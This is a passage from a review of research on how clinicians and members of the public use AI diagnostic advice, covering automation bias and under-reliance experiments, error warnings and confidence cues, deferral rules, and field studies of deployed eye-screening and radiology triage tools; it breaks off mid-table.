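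Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose the same six written cases. Half could read ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Reading the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group read them.

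Three doctors who did not know each participant's group scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% without inserted errors and 73.3% with them. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases without inserted errors and 76.1% with them.

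These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the other three were unaffected, the unadjusted difference of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on the three with errors. The loss was probably larger among the doctors who read the recommendations.

All the participants had completed a 20-hour AI course that taught them to evaluate its output critically, but they were still susceptible to wrong advice. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

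### The dispute over what the trial measured

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have had the same effect. A doctor who receives a mistaken opinion from a colleague, or a blood result that belongs to another patient, is also more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. On this view, the trial shows that wrong information misleads doctors, but not that they give special weight to a machine's advice.

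The trial cannot resolve the objection because its registered design, *Trust or Verify?*, has only two groups, and both received advice from ChatGPT. Researchers would need two more groups to learn what caused the difference. One would diagnose the cases without advice, which would show whether doctors did worse with wrong advice than with none. As it stands, part of the 14-point difference could exist because correct advice helped the control group.

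The other group would receive the same wrong advice, word for word, but would believe that it came from a colleague. This is the group that would decide the matter. The table shows invented scores on the altered cases under the two explanations:

| Group | If all wrong advice misleads equally | If doctors defer more to AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong advice from a "colleague" | 60% | 68% |
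| Wrong advice from an "AI" | 60% | 60% |

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues made this kind of comparison with chest X-rays. They told doctors that some of the advice came from an AI and some from a human expert. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever source they believed it came from, which supports the objection.

In double-read breast screening, a second reader sees each mammogram after the first has given an opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI as if it came from a person. Either the second readers were more sceptical of the AI or its mistakes were easier to spot. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8%) than with a person first (85.0%), because there were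 more false alarms.

The simulation with radiology residents recorded automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This method also counts mistakes that residents would have made alone, so a rate of agreement with wrong advice overstates how many mistakes the advice caused.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that studies of harm from relying on AI are too few or too limited in design to establish how large or lasting the effects are. The objection that doctors may be misled by any suggestion, whatever its source, is a good reason not to treat the 14 points as a measure of deference to machines. It matters less to a hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot, since patients are harmed either way and one faulty model can give the same wrong advice in many hospitals. But the hospital needs to know the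 cause to choose a remedy. If any suggestion misleads doctors, asking them to write down their own diagnosis first will help more than teaching them about the weaknesses of AI.

### Confidence and stated trust

Participants in Leroy, Lee and colleagues' *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) did not feel less sure after receiving wrong advice. Such doubt could lead a clinician to ask for a second opinion. The researchers gave 21 doctors and trainees the records of four children each and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism assessment. For two of the children, software underlined behaviours linked to autism and suggested a decision.

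When the software was right, participants made the correct decision in 20 of 32 cases (62.5%). When it was wrong, they did so in 4 of 10 cases (40%). Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.31 when the software was right and 1.40 when it was wrong.

Trainees made the wrong decision all four times that the software was wrong, while fully trained doctors were right in four of six such decisions. The difference fits the mammogram results, but ten decisions about two children are too few to measure the effect of experience. One of those children was also hard to assess without help. Participants were right about this child in three of six decisions without the software's suggestion and in two of six with it, even though the researchers had mistakenly left in a sentence saying that the child had autism.

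People may still accept wrong advice when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 written cases. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each recommendation, then learned whether it was right.

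Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, but they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected or failed to answer 112 of the 680 right ones. The trust ratings are averages, so they do not prove that the same person doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway. The participants came from an online panel that did not give the researchers proof of their qualifications, and diagnosis is not usually a nurse's job. The study therefore gives better evidence that trust and behaviour can differ than it gives about how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

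In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians also tended to give neutral or negative ratings to a language model's misleading answers, but their own diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse after they read those answers.

AI output can also raise confidence when it adds no new information. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing AI output. Some had changed their confidence but not their rating, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper distinguishes this passive reassurance from cases in which the AI drew residents' attention to something they had overlooked.

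### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. False marks moved inexperienced readers' aneurysm ratings across the whole scale, which is consistent with anchoring but could also result from simple deference to the AI. A better test would compare doctors who see the advice first with doctors who must give their own answer before seeing it. Answering first is unlikely to protect doctors fully against wrong advice, since the physicians in the blood-disease study gave their own diagnosis first and some still did worse after a misleading answer.

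Checking advice also takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. In the nurse study, participants' trust differed less between right and wrong recommendations in cases they found difficult. The researchers treat this finding as a hypothesis for later work because they examined many such relationships in a small sample.

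People sometimes follow wrong advice even when they can easily check it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a picture contained more dark or light cells. People can do this task well without help, and the AI's mistakes were noticeable. Participants still made more errors with the AI than without it.

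There is little direct evidence on whether time pressure makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. Half the participants in the nurse study had 45 seconds per case and accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations. The other half had no limit and accepted 49.5%, but they saw different cases, so the comparison does not test the time limit. The doctors in the chatbot trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Wrong advice can therefore mislead clinicians without time pressure, though time pressure might make the effect worse. Randomly assigning different time limits for the same cases would test this.

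The rarity of errors could matter in two ways. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which accurate computer marks reduced this effect, while inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers. A long run of correct advice may also build trust. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which users who saw an AI fail at the start were less inclined to follow it later.

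The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions and the nurse study with four, which may have encouraged participants to trust the AI. But participants in the nurse study accepted the first wrong recommendation in 28 of 68 cases (41%), less than the 50% average for all wrong recommendations. By the end, they had seen the AI fail 11 times and had received feedback after every case. People can therefore keep accepting wrong advice even when errors are common and visible.

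### Explanations

A doctor who can see why a system reached its conclusion may notice that the reasoning is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes this as a particular strength of language models, which can explain their conclusions in ordinary words.

Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations in a 2023 experiment in which clinicians judged whether hospital patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time at baseline, 75.9% with an AI's predictions, and 77.4% when explanations were added. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell below the baseline, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be systematically biased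 by patients' demographics.

The blood-disease study had a similar result with written reasoning. Physicians saw the language model's answer first and then its reasoning, which did not reduce the effect of misleading answers. The estimates are very imprecise, so a small benefit is possible.

Other experiments in this section also included explanations. The mammogram software displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, and the autism software underlined the sentences behind its suggestion. Participants often made the wrong decision even with these features, though neither experiment compared versions with and without them. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people performed when working with AI. One likely reason is that an explanation of a wrong answer can sound as plausible as an explanation of a right one.

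### Warnings about errors

Vicente and Matute used their invented disease to test warnings about AI errors. In the first of three experiments, 175 university students classified 60 tissue samples with help from an AI that was wrong 20% of the time, always in the same direction. They then classified 25 samples without the AI. Before starting, one group read that the AI was wrong in 20% of cases, another read that it was right in 80%, and a third received no figure.

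The two figures mean the same thing, but students who read about the 20% error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who read about the 80% accuracy rate. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they worked alone. Kim and Song had earlier found that giving either figure made people less likely to accept an AI's advice, but they found no difference between the two wordings, so the advantage of stating the error rate is uncertain.

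In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also made participants less likely to acquire the AI's bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. This group made fewer errors than people who received both the warning and the AI's help, so the warning only reduced the harm. Whether the AI's mistakes were false positives or false negatives made no significant difference.

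Students sorting coloured cells had no medical knowledge to draw on and no patient to worry about. A warning might help doctors more, because they can check the advice against what they know, but it might help them less once they have seen it hundreds of times, as happens with alerts.

### Accuracy cues and coloured signals

Dratsch suggested showing users how confident a system is in each output, according to RSNA. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with 72 doctors who had received AI training. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

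Half the design was familiar from the 2025 trial, but this time both groups received the errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set the doctors' expectations
- an accuracy rating for the recommendation in each case, with a traffic-light colour, based on the average rating from three language models of different families

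Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for a remedy tested on doctors, but the benefit could be small. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show whether the benchmark figure helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because doctors could use it to decide which recommendations to doubt, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case.

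The signal may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. ChatGPT did not make the planted errors, so other language models had a good chance of detecting them. If several models have learned the same false claim about a disease, they will tend to approve the same wrong recommendation, and the doctor will see a green light. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. A doctor who checked only the red cases would then miss 20% of the planted errors and 60% of the natural ones. A stronger trial would use errors the chatbot made on its own, and report separately how doctors did when the light was wrong.

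Dratsch also proposed teaching clinicians how a system reaches its results and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The experiments described here did not test either measure against a comparison group.

### Planted errors and real error rates

These are the shares of advice that were wrong in the main experiments:

| Experiment | Wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, first experiment | 20% |
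| Leroy and colleagues, autism | 24% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, last 40 mammograms | 30% |
| Nottingham eye-tracking study | 47% |
| Both chatbot trials in Pakistan | 50% |
| Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians | 52% |

Wrong results are much rarer in breast screening than in the mammogram experiment, where the rate was 30%. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. When radiologists used AI, about 15 in 1,000 women had a false alarm, and 1.55 in 1,000 had a cancer that appeared between screening rounds. Together, these wrong results affected about 1.7% of women.

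The difference is much larger for missed cancers. The eye-tracking study included 14 missed cancers in 60 cases, or 233 per 1,000, about 150 times the Swedish rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds. These comparisons are rough. The Swedish figures count mistakes that remained after radiologists had read the images, so the AI alone may have made more. But some cancers that appear between rounds were not visible at screening, so not all of them were missed.

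Errors are more common in other uses of AI. An autonomous system for diabetic eye disease, also described by Sánchez, missed about 13% of cases and wrongly flagged about 9% of healthy eyes. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged by the second version of Epic's sepsis model did not have sepsis, a higher share of wrong output than in any of these experiments.

Planting many wrong suggestions in an experiment exaggerates their effect on average accuracy. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the last 40 images correctly. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded in the same way, they would have rated about 78% correctly. But the few women with wrong suggestions would have been just as likely to have their mammograms misrated.

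Researchers plant so many errors because realistic rates would make these experiments very long. If suggestions were wrong in 2% of cases, each radiologist would have to read about 600 mammograms to encounter 12 wrong suggestions. At the Swedish rate of cancers found between screening rounds, a radiologist would have to read about 9,000 mammograms to encounter 14 missed cancers.

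## Experiments in which correct advice goes unused or the input is poor

Correct advice does not help a patient if the clinician overrides it or gives it too little weight, which is called under-reliance. People also affect the advice itself, because they choose which image or symptoms to enter into the system.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists read some X-rays with an AI's predictions and some without, and had the patient's clinical history for about half of them. The AI used only the X-ray. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if the average of five experienced chest radiologists' probability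 estimates was above 50%.

The AI's AUROC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. But on average, the radiologists' estimates were no closer to the expert standard with the AI than without it. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they did not ignore it. The clinical history, which was not given to the AI, did make their estimates 4% more accurate.

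To explain this, Agarwal's group fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log-odds of final estimate = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. If the two sources were independent, an ideal user would give each a weight of 1.

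Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the radiologist gives full weight to both the initial estimate and the prediction, the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, the probability rises only to 35%. A radiologist who recommends follow-up at 50% or above would therefore not recommend it, although the evidence supports it.

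Giving the AI too little weight wastes good evidence, but it does not explain why the AI made some estimates worse. The researchers attribute that to radiologists treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 50%, and the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual rate, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and raises the estimate. But the AI's estimate is probably based on the same shadow and gives it less weight, which may be a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate. Consistent with this explanation, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, whereas correct use of the information would have lowered them.

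### Gains and losses behind an average of zero

The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. These effects can cancel out. In an invented example, radiologists working alone make 60 errors on 600 X-rays where the AI is confident and 80 errors on 400 where it is uncertain. If the AI reduces the first number to 40 and raises the second to 100, the total is still 140. A study that reported only the total would show no effect, although the AI had changed the results for many patients.

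Agarwal and colleagues also report that 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. This is weaker evidence of differences between radiologists, because about half would appear to improve by chance even if the AI had no effect. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by measuring how much the AI reduced the error in each radiologist's probability estimates across 15 conditions, using data from 140 of the participants. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

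Most of the 140 radiologists had read only 30 patients with the AI and 30 without it, so the estimate for any one person is imprecise and real differences would be hard to predict. A hospital still has little basis for giving the tool only to junior staff or weaker readers. Agarwal's group cite later work in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from the AI, which makes that skill a more promising predictor.

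### Showing doctors where they disagree with the AI

Doctors also under-rely on language models. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed written cases no better than doctors with their usual resources, and did worse than the model alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to solve this with a customised GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The doctor and the model each assessed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both sets of diagnoses.

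The 70 doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's answer first and 82% when they gave their own answer first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The model alone scored nearly 90%. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's assessment and fell in 12.

The trial doesn't prove that comparing opinions caused the improvement, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. The 75% also came from the first answers of doctors who later saw the model's assessment, so some of that group's gain could have come from thinking about the case twice.

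### Who gains most from correct advice

Less experienced doctors make more mistakes for an AI to correct, but they may also be less able to use its help. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Five of the X-rays showed a subtle collapsed lung, five showed an obvious one and ten showed none. After giving their opinion, the doctors saw the AI's output, which was correct every time, and said whether they would order a CT scan.

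In the table, a doctor counts as having "caught" a subtle collapsed lung if they recognised it before seeing the AI's mark or ordered a scan afterwards. The last column shows the share of initially missed or uncertain cases in which the doctor ordered a scan.

| Doctors | Recognised without AI | Caught by the end | Missed or uncertain cases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 50% | 80% | 59% |
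| Emergency medicine residents | 58% | 89% | 75% |
| Emergency medicine specialists | 63% | 92% | 79% |

All three groups gained about 30 percentage points with correct advice. General practitioners had the most errors to correct but corrected the smallest share of them, so the advice did not close their gap with specialists.

The share of the 20 X-rays for which recent graduates would order a scan rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 13 to 14 points among more experienced doctors. But not all the extra scans were useful. General practitioners ordered about as many for obvious collapsed lungs, which most had already recognised, as for subtle ones.

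When doctors had firmly ruled out a subtle collapsed lung, they did not order a scan in 128 of 339 cases (38%), even after the AI had correctly marked it. Some of these doctors may have accepted the mark and decided they could treat the patient without a scan. The questionnaire gave them no way to report this, or to report that the AI had prompted a scan. About 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other. Without those answers, the increase in scans for subtle cases falls from 35 points to 19. The definition of "caught" also means that the measured result can only improve with AI, because a doctor who recognised the condition and then changed their mind still counts as a success.

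Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, report much larger differences between doctors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose illnesses. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up. The paper's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

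The gain was 35 percentage points for the quarter of doctors who were least accurate without help, and close to zero for the best half. It was 44 points for the hardest quarter of cases, but accuracy fell by 8 points for the easiest quarter. The researchers call these results exploratory. Chance could explain much of the pattern, because they ranked doctors and cases by the same unassisted results that they then compared with the assisted ones. Each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If doctors normally solve a case 60% of the time, all three will fail about 6% of the time, and the case will be classed as very hard. Doctors with a useless assistant would still solve it 60% of the time, so accuracy would appear to rise by 60 points. Similarly, lucky results would get some cases classed as easy, and accuracy on those would then appear to fall. A fairer test would rank doctors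 and cases on consultations that aren't used to measure the gain.

The same study directly measured under-reliance. In 89 consultations, doctors could see the assistant's leading suggestion and it was correct, but their own first diagnosis differed from it in 16 (18%). When the suggestion was correct but hidden, their first diagnosis differed in 26 of 73 consultations (36%). Seeing correct advice therefore probably helped, although doctors still didn't adopt it in nearly one case in five.

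Reviews of other image-reading tools do not show a consistent advantage for junior staff:

- *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant improvement with AI among either junior or senior radiologists.
- *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians using AI still performed worse than senior ones using it, after allowing for the type of scan.

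In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 experiment, the least experienced readers improved most, but the overall gain, from 75.4% to 78.3%, could have been due to chance.

### Members of the public using chatbots

The written-case tests described earlier gave chatbots all the relevant facts, but patients must decide which facts to mention. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they chose. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then said what might be wrong and what kind of care they would seek.

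| | Chatbots given the full description | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using the chatbots did no better on either measure than people using their own sources. In the transcripts, users often left important details out of their first message, and the chatbots named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Even when a chatbot named one, many users did not include it in their own answer. The chatbots usually suggested several possible conditions, and people without medical training had to decide which to take seriously.

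Roughly a quarter of the correct answers were therefore lost before the chatbot replied, and another third or more were lost afterwards. A better model might recover some of the first group by asking for missing details. To recover the second group, it would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most. The models' own accuracy was a major limit on the choice of care, since they were right little more than half the time even with the full description.

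These models are now old, and the participants were not ill, so the percentages may not apply to patients using current products. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations did not predict how people performed. This is a reason for caution about the Spanish study, in which a language model played every patient and may have answered questions more clearly than real patients would.

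### Twenty operators scanning the same five patients

An ultrasound image depends on where the operator holds the probe, how hard they press and which frame they save. Most tests of ultrasound AI use images that experts have already chosen. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) instead had 20 operators scan the same five volunteers, one of whom had thyroid cancer. The operators were eight medical students and 12 trainee ear, nose and throat doctors, nine of them senior. Each froze one image per volunteer and selected the nodule, which Samsung's S-Detect software then classified as possibly benign or possibly malignant.

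The software's accuracy averaged 71%, but with only five patients, it ranged from 40% (two correct answers) for some operators to 100% (five) for others. It was no more accurate for senior trainees (72%) than for students (74%), even though experts had rated the seniors' scanning skills much higher. General skill with ultrasound may therefore not ensure an image that suits the software.

The results also varied greatly by patient:

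| Patient's nodule | Correct software diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 15% |
| Benign cyst | 100% |
| Benign tumour (adenoma) | 100% |
| First benign goitre nodule | 90% |
| Second benign goitre nodule | 55% |

Software that labelled every nodule benign would have scored 80%, higher than the actual average, and missed the cancer every time. The operator mattered most for the second goitre nodule, where the software's answers were almost evenly split. The software missed the cancer for most operators, which suggests that this tumour was hard for the software to classify however people scanned it.

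The operators also decided whether each patient needed a biopsy, before and after seeing the software's answer. They agreed with a panel of experts about 70% of the time both times. They changed 11 decisions, seven from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. These numbers are too small to show that the software did harm.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn against generalising from so few patients. Another thyroid study, *Super-resolution ultrasound radiomics for pre-FNA prediction of nondiagnostic (Bethesda I) thyroid nodules*, found no systematic effect of the operator on its model's errors. Its operators worked at a single centre with standard machine settings, and its model performed a different task, so both results can be right. Hospitals could reduce the problem by standardising how staff take images. Li and Wang also recommend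 that software check image quality and give no result when the image is unsuitable.

### Leaving cases to the clinician

Software that declines to answer leaves the case to a clinician, which is a simple form of deferral. A more general deferral rule decides which cases the AI handles and which go to a person. Agarwal and colleagues learned such a rule from their experiment in four steps:

1. They grouped the cases by the AI's predicted probability of disease.
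2. For each group, they estimated the harm from errors by the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI.
3. They converted the harm into money and added the cost of the radiologist's time.
4. They assigned each group to the option with the lowest total cost.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays, in which all errors are equally harmful:

| AI's predicted probability | X-rays | Errors by AI alone | Errors by radiologist alone | Errors by radiologist with AI |
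|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 700 | 21 | 35 | 28 |
| 20% to 80% | 200 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Above 80% | 100 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

If the hospital uses the same option for every patient, none of the three is much better than the others. But if the AI handles the first and last groups and a radiologist working alone reads the middle group, the total falls to 79 errors. The radiologist also reads 200 X-rays instead of 1,000.

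In the experiment, the best rule likewise assigned most patients to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's predictions, because of the mistakes described earlier. If the radiologists had correctly combined the predictions with their own assessments, the best rule would have given them the AI's help in many more cases. Training radiologists to do this might be an alternative to withholding the predictions. The experiment did not test such training, although participants had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started.

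A deferral rule can also hide a failure in a subgroup. Suppose 20 of the 700 low-probability X-rays come from patients with an unusual form of disease. The AI misses ten of these patients, while a radiologist would miss two. The rule still gives all 700 X-rays to the AI because the AI makes fewer errors than radiologists across the whole group. As a result, eight more patients go undiagnosed than if a radiologist had read the X-rays. The rule defers cases only when the AI's score is uncertain, so it doesn't catch those where the AI is confident but wrong.

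Agarwal's group evaluated their rule on data from completed readings, so radiologists never worked under it. In practice, a radiologist who received only the uncertain cases would see a higher share of difficult images and might become slower or more willing to report disease. The radiologist could also infer something about the AI's prediction from knowing that it had deferred the case, even if the software didn't display the prediction.

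The Swedish MASAI trial prospectively tested a related rule, in which the AI's risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether it is safe to leave some patients to the AI alone.

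## Observation of deployed systems in daily clinical work

In most experiments on clinicians, the software produces an answer in time for the participant to use it. In a working clinic, a photograph may be too dark for the software to grade, or the answer may arrive after the doctor has already acted. Researchers can find such problems by watching staff at work, or by comparing a hospital's records from before and after it introduced a system.

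### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand over eight months, while a separate study measured the software's accuracy. Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures to an ophthalmologist, typically in batches covering several weeks, and answers usually took another week or two. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the software was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

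The software had learned from high-quality photographs and rejected any image below a set standard. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that the cost and travel led some nurses to discourage patients from joining the study. The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

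Rejecting a poor photograph is reasonable, because blur can hide disease. But an accuracy figure based only on the images the software grades leaves out the patients whose photographs it rejects. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and the software rejects 20% of the photographs from both ill and healthy people. It detects 72 of the 80 remaining cases, or 90%. If half the patients with rejected photographs see a specialist, who finds every case among them, the total rises to 82. The software's measured sensitivity is 90%, but the programme finds 82% of the disease and refers 180 healthy people to a specialist. The programme would find less of the disease in a clinic where a darker room spoils more photographs, or among patients who cannot take a day off work to see the specialist.

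Beede, the lead researcher, says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that her team changed the referral rule in response, so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The researchers worked for Google, and this kind of fieldwork is better at finding problems than at measuring how often they occur, but the study gave the company specific things to fix.

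*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested the software at nine Thai primary care sites. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who also graded the images, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. Its accuracy therefore held up in ordinary clinics. However, slow connections and problems with cameras and operators still had no validated solutions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

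Poor images are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from nine primary care settings were three times more likely to be unusable than those from two eye clinics.

Other programmes have changed when and where they screen. Cybersight's *Technology-Enabled Eye Screening Programs* describes one in which the camera is next door to the diabetes doctor's office, and a nurse screens patients before their appointment so that they can take the report in with them. At clinics that screened after the appointment, some patients left without being screened because they had other things to do.

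Google has since expanded its own programme, and its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports more than 200,000 patients screened. Google Research says patients can receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. A clinic cannot tell from either figure how many photographs the software will reject there, or how many referred patients will reach a specialist.

### Flags in the reading queue

Savage and colleagues (2024) evaluated a tool from the company Aidoc that flags CT scans with signs of brain haemorrhage, so that a radiologist can read them sooner. They studied 9,954 scans from 7,371 patients at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. These results come from Willemink, in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, and Enesco, in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*:

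| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Average time to report a haemorrhage | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

The fall in accuracy means about three more errors per 1,000 scans. The lower specificity added five false alarms per 1,000 scans without a haemorrhage, which is enough to explain the extra errors. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* says reporting times increased, but the difference of 2.8 minutes could easily be due to chance.

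A correct flag can fail to save time because it shortens only the wait before a radiologist opens the scan. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) analyses this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treating radiologists as servers and scans as customers. In the simplest case, one radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. If scans arrive at random and reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), the average wait is:

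wait = S × b/(1 − b)

Here S is the average reading time and b is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. A flagged scan goes to the front, so it waits only for the radiologist to finish the current scan. If flags are rare, that takes S × b on average. With a reading time of 10 minutes, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Wait without a flag | Wait with a flag | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
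| 50% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |

The same software, with the same accuracy, saves 16 times as much on the busiest list as on the quietest.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, tested a more detailed version of this model, which allows for several radiologists and for the software's errors. The researchers, from the FDA and the University of Chicago, used 11,252 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) from before and after the Chicago hospital began using another Aidoc tool. For scans that showed a clot, the average time to a first report was:

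| | Before AI | After AI | Time saved | Saving predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 29.6 minutes |
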